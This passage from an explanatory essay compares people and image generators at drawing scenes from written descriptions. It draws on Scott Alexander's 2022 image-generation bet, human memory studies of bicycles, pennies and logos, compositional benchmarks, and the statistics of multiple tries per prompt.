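None of the 2026 results came from running the bet's amended test. The 20 optimization papers come closest, but they were all from one field and the system got only 13 entirely right. Theo's seven papers covered more fields, but five of them relied on cited results that Theo took as axioms. The Fermat proof is much harder than a typical paper, but one success can't show that a system would get 20 papers right in a row. On 3 September, Marcus said he knew of no AI success at any of the ten tasks. He was right about this one in the sense that nobody had run the test. Buzzard's post about the Fermat proof appeared the next day.

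The judges will also have to decide how much human help to allow. The bettors wrote "with little or no human involvement" into the tasks on books, screenplays and discoveries, but not into the proof task. Experts spent six person-months on the logic textbook, which would be well over the bet's guide of ten person-weeks per task, but a few weeks of expert corrections to the optimization papers might be within it on a generous reading.

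Computing costs shouldn't stop anyone from running the test before the end of 2027. Bai and colleagues' system used about 2.2 billion tokens on its 20 papers, less than 3% of what the combinatorics textbook took. At the same average price per token, that would cost about $2,700. Paying experts to compare the formal statements with the papers would probably cost more.

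## How do people and image generators compare at drawing what is described?

Lean marks the step where a proof goes wrong, but when a picture doesn't match its description, the reason is often unclear. One prompt in a bet that Scott Alexander made in 2022 was "a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick". Getting it right takes three abilities:

- understanding the description, including that the fox is the one wearing lipstick
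- knowing what the objects look like, so that the fox doesn't come out as a cat
- executing the picture, so that it looks like a 3D render

A seven-year-old might draw a stick figure in a round helmet, holding a blob with pointed ears and bright red lips. The drawing would not look like a 3D render, but it would show that the child understood the description. In 2022, DALL-E 2 made polished pictures but put the lipstick on the astronaut. When Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 above most people, they were mainly rating its execution.

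### Bicycles, pennies and apples

Much of the evidence that people draw badly concerns their knowledge of what objects look like. Lawson (2006), in *The science of cycology*, gave 81 people a sketch of a bicycle with parts missing and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the rest of the frame. They were psychology students, prospective students and parents, and few cycled regularly. Of the 81, 44% made at least one mistake that would have seriously impaired the bicycle. The most common mistakes involved the chain. It should run from the pedals to the back wheel, but people who got it wrong typically looped it around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

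Lawson also had people choose the correct picture of each part from four alternatives, which requires no drawing. They did almost as badly. She then tested three more groups:

| Group | People | At least one mistake in drawing | At least one mistake in choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Keen cyclists | 68 | 9% | 13% |
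| Non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 58 | 16% | 12% |

The hint didn't help. The second group did worse than the first mainly because it included more women, who made more mistakes in this study. Participants did better if they were keen cyclists or had a bicycle to look at. Having learned to ride wasn't enough, since 97% of the participants who rarely or never cycled had done so.

People remember smaller objects poorly too. In *Long-Term Memory for a Common Object*, Nickerson and Adams (1979) asked 20 American adults to draw a penny from memory. The median person recalled and correctly placed three of eight features. In *The Apple of the mind's eye*, Blake, Nazarian and Castel (2015) asked 85 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to draw the Apple logo, and scored the drawings on 14 features. One student drew it perfectly, and only seven made three errors or fewer,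 although 52 of the 85 used only Apple products. When the students were asked to pick the real logo from eight similar versions, 47% succeeded, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing.

The students didn't expect to do so badly. Blake and colleagues asked another 26 students how confident they were before and after drawing the logo, and their average confidence fell from 8.6 out of 10 to 5.5. So when people say that anyone could draw something, that is weak evidence that it's true.

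These failures probably come more from lack of study than from lack of ability. *On the Long-Term Retention of Studied and Understudied U.S. Coins* reports that people who studied an unfamiliar dime for one minute recalled it better than the penny they had handled for years. We seldom need to know which way the head on a coin faces, so we don't learn it.

### Why people copy badly

Most adults also draw badly when the object is in front of them. In 1997 the psychologists Cohen and Bennett proposed four possible causes: people misperceive the object, misperceive their own drawing, control their hands poorly, or make poor decisions about what to put on the paper. Chamberlain and Wagemans's *The genesis of errors in drawing* describes how the experiments separated these causes. Participants drew and traced both a photograph and a tracing. Tracing requires a steady hand but no judgement of proportions.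 Since participants made larger errors when drawing than when tracing, Cohen and Bennett concluded that the main cause was misperceiving the object and that poor hand control mattered very little.

That conclusion may be too simple. Drawing, unlike tracing, requires people to remember the object while they look down at the paper, so memory could explain part of the difference. A 2015 study also found that people who were good at noticing changes in both the object and their own drawing drew better. This suggests that Cohen and Bennett underrated how much it matters to see your own drawing accurately.

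Knowing what an object looks like can also make people draw it less accurately. In one experiment that Chamberlain and Wagemans review, people copied a parallelogram less accurately when extra lines made it look like a table. They seem to have drawn the tabletop they knew instead of the shape on the page.

None of this does much to excuse people's mistakes on a compositional prompt. A fox drawn with too long a snout is still recognizable as a fox, and putting the lipstick on the right animal takes no copying skill.

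### Scott Alexander's bet

When DALL-E 2 came out in 2022, it couldn't reliably draw a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right. Alexander expected a few months of research to solve such problems. A commenter called Vitor replied that they were "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a human-level AI. They bet $100 on what the best image generator would be able to do on 1 June 2025, using five prompts:

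- a stained-glass scene of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

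The model would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. If the two men disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

That September, Alexander said he had won in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted one robot as a farmer partly because it wore a hat.

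Readers protested, so Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, had ten of its graders judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on the best llama, because the bell looked like a globe and some weren't sure it was attached to the llama. They rejected the rest, and Alexander agreed to wait.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
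| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI's graders |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI's graders |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | 0 | Surge AI's graders |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, ChatGPT 4o drew all five pictures correctly on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

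The dispute over Imagen shows how much "correct in every particular" depends on the judges. If the rule had required all ten graders to agree, even the best cat would have failed, because one grader thought the picture didn't look like an oil painting and the setting didn't look much like a factory. Some graders also pointed out that the prompt was ambiguous, since the man could be wearing the top hat, though most took it to be the cat.

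The prompts also mix the three abilities. In December 2024, Alexander failed Imagen 3's raven picture because it wasn't stained glass, which is a fault of execution. Most people could arrange the woman, the raven and the key correctly, but few could make the result look like stained glass. Under a strict reading of the rules, an ordinary adult with a pencil would have failed all five prompts.

### What ten tries per prompt do

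The ten tries make the test far easier than it sounds. If a model gets each picture right with probability p, and its tries are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten is right is

s = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

The chance of passing at least three prompts out of five is then

P(pass) = 10s³(1 − s)² + 5s⁴(1 − s) + s⁵

| Pictures the model gets right | At least one right in ten | Passes with ten tries per prompt | Passes with one try per prompt |
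|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 50% |

A model that draws the wrong picture four times out of five would almost certainly win the bet for Alexander. Repeated tries can even hide a complete failure to interpret the description. Suppose that a model draws astronauts and foxes well but puts the lipstick on one or the other at random. About half its pictures will be right, so at least one of the ten almost certainly will be. Even if the model placed three such details at random, at least one of the ten pictures would have all three right 74% of the time.

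The table assumes that a model is equally good at every prompt, which wasn't true of DALL-E 3. Surge AI found that nine of its ten cats and two of its ten farmers were right, but none of its llamas, ravens or astronauts were. A model with the same overall success rate, 11 out of 50 or 22%, on every prompt would have passed more than 99% of the time. DALL-E 3 failed because its successes were concentrated on two prompts. Its pass on the farmer prompt was also partly luck. If its true success rate there was 20%, another batch of ten would contain no correct farmer about one time in nine. Another Google model, Parti, narrowly missed passing in 2022 because it didn't get a third prompt right until its eleventh picture.

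ChatGPT 4o didn't need the extra tries. A model that gets 20% of pictures right would get five in a row only about once in 3,000 times, so 4o must have been much better than that on these prompts. But the prompts had been public for three years, so some of the pictures people had made for them could have been in its training data.

### Horses riding astronauts

Around the same time, Marcus was still finding plenty of failures. In 2022 he had pointed out that image generators could draw an astronaut riding a horse but not a horse riding an astronaut. *Image generation* reports that he tried the second prompt again in 2025 with Google's Imagen 4, and all four pictures were wrong. He asked for a stack of coloured blocks, and the result was close but wrong. When he asked for a bicycle with its parts labelled, the picture had a floating saddle and labels such as "pajutpiend".

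Four failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 50%, so Imagen 4 might still have passed this prompt under the bet's rules. But Marcus was asking whether users could rely on the model to interpret a prompt correctly, not whether they could eventually get the right picture from it. By that standard, four straight failures are bad enough.

In November 2024, Marcus (2024) and Davis tested whether extra tries help by giving ChatGPT 17 prompts about parts of objects, such as a rabbit with four ears or a violin without a bridge. When a picture was wrong, they explained the problem and let it try again, up to twice. It got two prompts right on the first try, one on the second and one on the third, and failed the other 13. Marcus and Davis warn against drawing conclusions from so few examples, but the failures are hard to blame on carelessness, since most of them persisted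 after two explanations.

ChatGPT's written replies make it harder to say what went wrong. It wrote "a violin with strings but no bridge" and then showed a violin with a bridge. Repeating a request doesn't take much understanding, but the language model may have understood the prompt while the image generator it was using, DALL-E 3, did not. Knowing that would help an engineer, but the user got the wrong picture either way.

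*Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested Marcus's idea more systematically on DALL-E 3, though studies of that model and DALL-E 2 are now mainly of historical interest. People judged whether DALL-E 3's pictures matched prompts such as "a tiger chasing a rabbit". For "on", "in" and "near", on average more than 80% of the judges accepted a picture, compared with under 40% for DALL-E 2. DALL-E 3 did worse when the roles were reversed, so that the rabbit chased the tiger. The reversal made almost no difference for "near" and "touching", where swapping the two objects doesn't change the meaning. DALL-E 3 also struggled with most prompts that combined two relations, such as a spoon tied to a box that is near a cylinder.

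This pattern suggests that DALL-E 3 relied partly on which things usually go together. People's drawings also shift towards what is familiar, as they did when people copied the parallelogram as a tabletop. But an adult who reads "a rabbit chasing a tiger" can draw the rabbit behind the tiger.

### Clocks, counting and crowded scenes

Clock faces are a good test because drawing one takes little skill. At 3:20 the minute hand points to the 4, 120° clockwise from the top, and the hour hand is a third of the way from the 3 to the 4, at 100°. When Marcus asked Imagen 4 for a watch showing 3:20, it drew a watch showing roughly 10:10, the time on most watches in advertisements. Most adults would do better. Doctors ask patients to draw a clock showing a given time as a quick check for dementia, which works only if healthy people can usually do it.

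Image generators also have trouble drawing the right number of objects. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) survey research on counting, spatial relations and negation (leaving out what the prompt excludes) in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, and report that counting errors grow roughly in proportion to nᵝ, where n is the number of objects and β is between 1.2 and 1.5. Doubling the number of objects would multiply the error by between 2.3 and 2.8, at least until nearly every picture is wrong. A person drawing twelve eggs can count them as they go and add one if there are only eleven.

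Image generators are less likely to get a picture right when the prompt combines several requirements. If a model handles counting, position and negation correctly 70% of the time each, and these are independent, it should get all three right 0.7³ = 34% of the time. Vatsa and colleagues say that models do worse than this because meeting one requirement interferes with meeting another. For example, a model may get the layout right but draw the wrong number of objects.

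The survey shows failures by three models from 2025: GPT-Image-1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-Imagine. One prompt describes a car park with eight rows, of which five are full and three have empty spaces. It also asks for two entrances on perpendicular sides, three lamp posts that aren't in a straight line, and no occupied disabled spaces. The survey calls a simpler prompt, three red apples to the left of a vase without flowers, "trivial for humans". That seems right for the apples, but most people would need scrap paper and a few corrections to draw the car park.

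*Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) was a larger test with even more crowded scenes. It gave 27 image generators 1,080 prompts. Some named about 25 objects, and others listed about 20 properties of one object or about 15 relations between objects. An AI model checked each picture against a list of yes-or-no questions. The generators were getting steadily better at combining everything in a prompt, but their ability was still limited. They did even worse when they had to work out something the prompt only implied, such as the puddle after a glass of water falls off a table.

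Checklist scoring is much more lenient than the bet's rule. A picture with 24 of 25 objects right scores 96% on a checklist but fails if everything has to be correct. If a model had an independent 95% chance of getting each object right, it would draw all 25 correctly only 28% of the time.

The models in these examples date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't infer from their failures what the best image generators can do in late 2026. The survey's conclusion that scaling up current systems can't close the gap also goes further than its evidence. Vitor made much the same prediction in 2022 and lost his bet within three years, although the prompts in the bet were far less crowded than these.

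### Can a smart person draw anything you describe?

After winning the bet, Alexander gave ChatGPT 4o a harder prompt. He asked for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a red basketball under its arm, and reading a newspaper with a particular headline. A raven on the fox's shoulder had to have a key in its mouth. The model couldn't get it quite right. Alexander saw this as a problem for his view that people and AIs differ mainly in degree, because he thought "a smart human can complete an arbitrarily complicated prompt".

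It's certainly not true of a person who hears the prompt once and has to draw it from memory. Alexander suspects that the AI is in a similar position, although he admits that he can't prove it and that the AI has access to the prompt throughout.

A person who can reread the prompt, erase mistakes and take as long as they like will do far better. Suppose that a prompt has 100 details and that someone gets each one wrong 5% of the time. Without checking, they have a 0.6% chance of a perfect picture. Now suppose that each time they check the picture against the prompt, they find and fix 80% of the remaining mistakes. If s is the initial error rate, c the share of mistakes they catch in each check, k the number of checks and N the number of details, then

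P(perfect picture) = (1 − s(1 − c)ᵏ)ᴺ

One check raises the chance to 37%, two raise it to 82% and three to 96%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a careful person can cope with prompts that are too long to remember. Checking depends on seeing what is wrong with your drawing, which is easy if the raven is missing and harder if the proportions are off.

Patience is not always enough to draw what a prompt describes. Someone who adds the lamp posts to the car park last may find that the only free space puts them in a straight line, and then has to move the rows. Some short prompts are also extremely hard. "A map of 500 countries in three colours, with no two neighbours the same colour" is easy to understand, but no known method solves every such puzzle quickly, and some maps have no solution. A prompt with ten million details would take a person longer than a lifetime to draw.

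Alexander's claim is also implausible if the drawing has to be good, because a smart person who can't paint won't produce a good oil painting by rereading the prompt. The claim seems right if it only covers rough sketches with everything in the right place. Given enough time, a smart adult can sketch almost any consistent scene that somebody would plausibly ask for, and the fox with the newspaper would take a few minutes.

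A fair comparison would let the machine work the same way. Alexander expects the problem to disappear once AIs can draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue. An AI could also write a short program to place the objects, which would get the clock hands and the number of eggs exactly right. But revising helps only if the system can fix the mistakes it finds. When Marcus asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey, it drew a tree growing out of the monkey, acknowledged the error and still couldn't correct it.

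### Giving people and machines the same prompts

Surge AI came close to a direct comparison in 2022, when it asked its graders to draw pixel art of a robot farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. It published a few of the drawings and asked readers whether they matched the prompt better than Imagen's, but didn't score them. Fu and colleagues compared people with models at interpreting pictures rather than drawing them. People did much better, especially when there were more than five objects.

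A proper comparison would need new prompts, ranging from two objects and one relation to scenes as dense as the car park. Ordinary adults, professional illustrators and several models would draw them, with the same number of tries and the same chance to revise. Giving reference photographs to half of the people and half of the models' runs would show how many mistakes come from not knowing what the objects look like. The researchers would need about 200 pictures from each group being compared to tell a 90% success rate from an 80% one with reasonable confidence.

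The judges would have to ignore how well the pictures are drawn, which is difficult when one is a pencil sketch and the other looks like a photograph. One solution is to have people and models arrange the same ready-made images of foxes, ravens and so on, so that drawing skill hardly matters. Another is to show the pictures to people who haven't read the prompt and ask them to describe what they see. Surge AI did this with DALL-E 3's two best attempts at the astronaut and the fox. People who saw one picture described a fox floating in front of the astronaut, not one in the astronaut's arms. One person who saw the other thought the lipstick was a cherry popping out of the fox's mouth. Someone who knew the prompt could easily have accepted both pictures.

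### Which people for which ability?

A fair test of how well an image generator understands a description compares it with ordinary adults who are allowed to draw stick figures and correct their mistakes. Nearly all of them could presumably draw a horse on top of an astronaut, so a generator that can't do it after several tries is probably worse than they are at understanding descriptions. The fact that most people can't draw well doesn't excuse the failure.

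The choice of people matters more when a machine doesn't know what an object looks like. In Lawson's first group, 44% got the bicycle wrong. If a machine that matched those people failed equally often, a machine below their level could fail at most 1/0.44, or about 2.3, times as often. The limit is about 11 when the comparison is with the keen cyclists, 9% of whom made a mistake. It is only about 1.01 for drawing the Apple logo perfectly from memory, which 84 of 85 students failed to do.

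The keen cyclists are the better comparison for an image generator trained on many pictures of bicycles, just as Lean users are for a model trained on Lean code. If the test isn't meant to measure memory, both the people and the generator should have a photograph to look at.

Evaluators should compare an image generator's execution with that of people trained in the medium, such as illustrators for an oil painting or 3D artists for a render. A generator can fall short of them and still draw far better than most adults, so poor execution is weak evidence about whether it matches people in general.

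Marcus's labelled bicycle involves all three abilities. Someone who had never looked closely at a bicycle might make a mistake like the floating saddle. But an adult who didn't know what a part was called would leave it blank or guess a real word rather than write a nonsense label.
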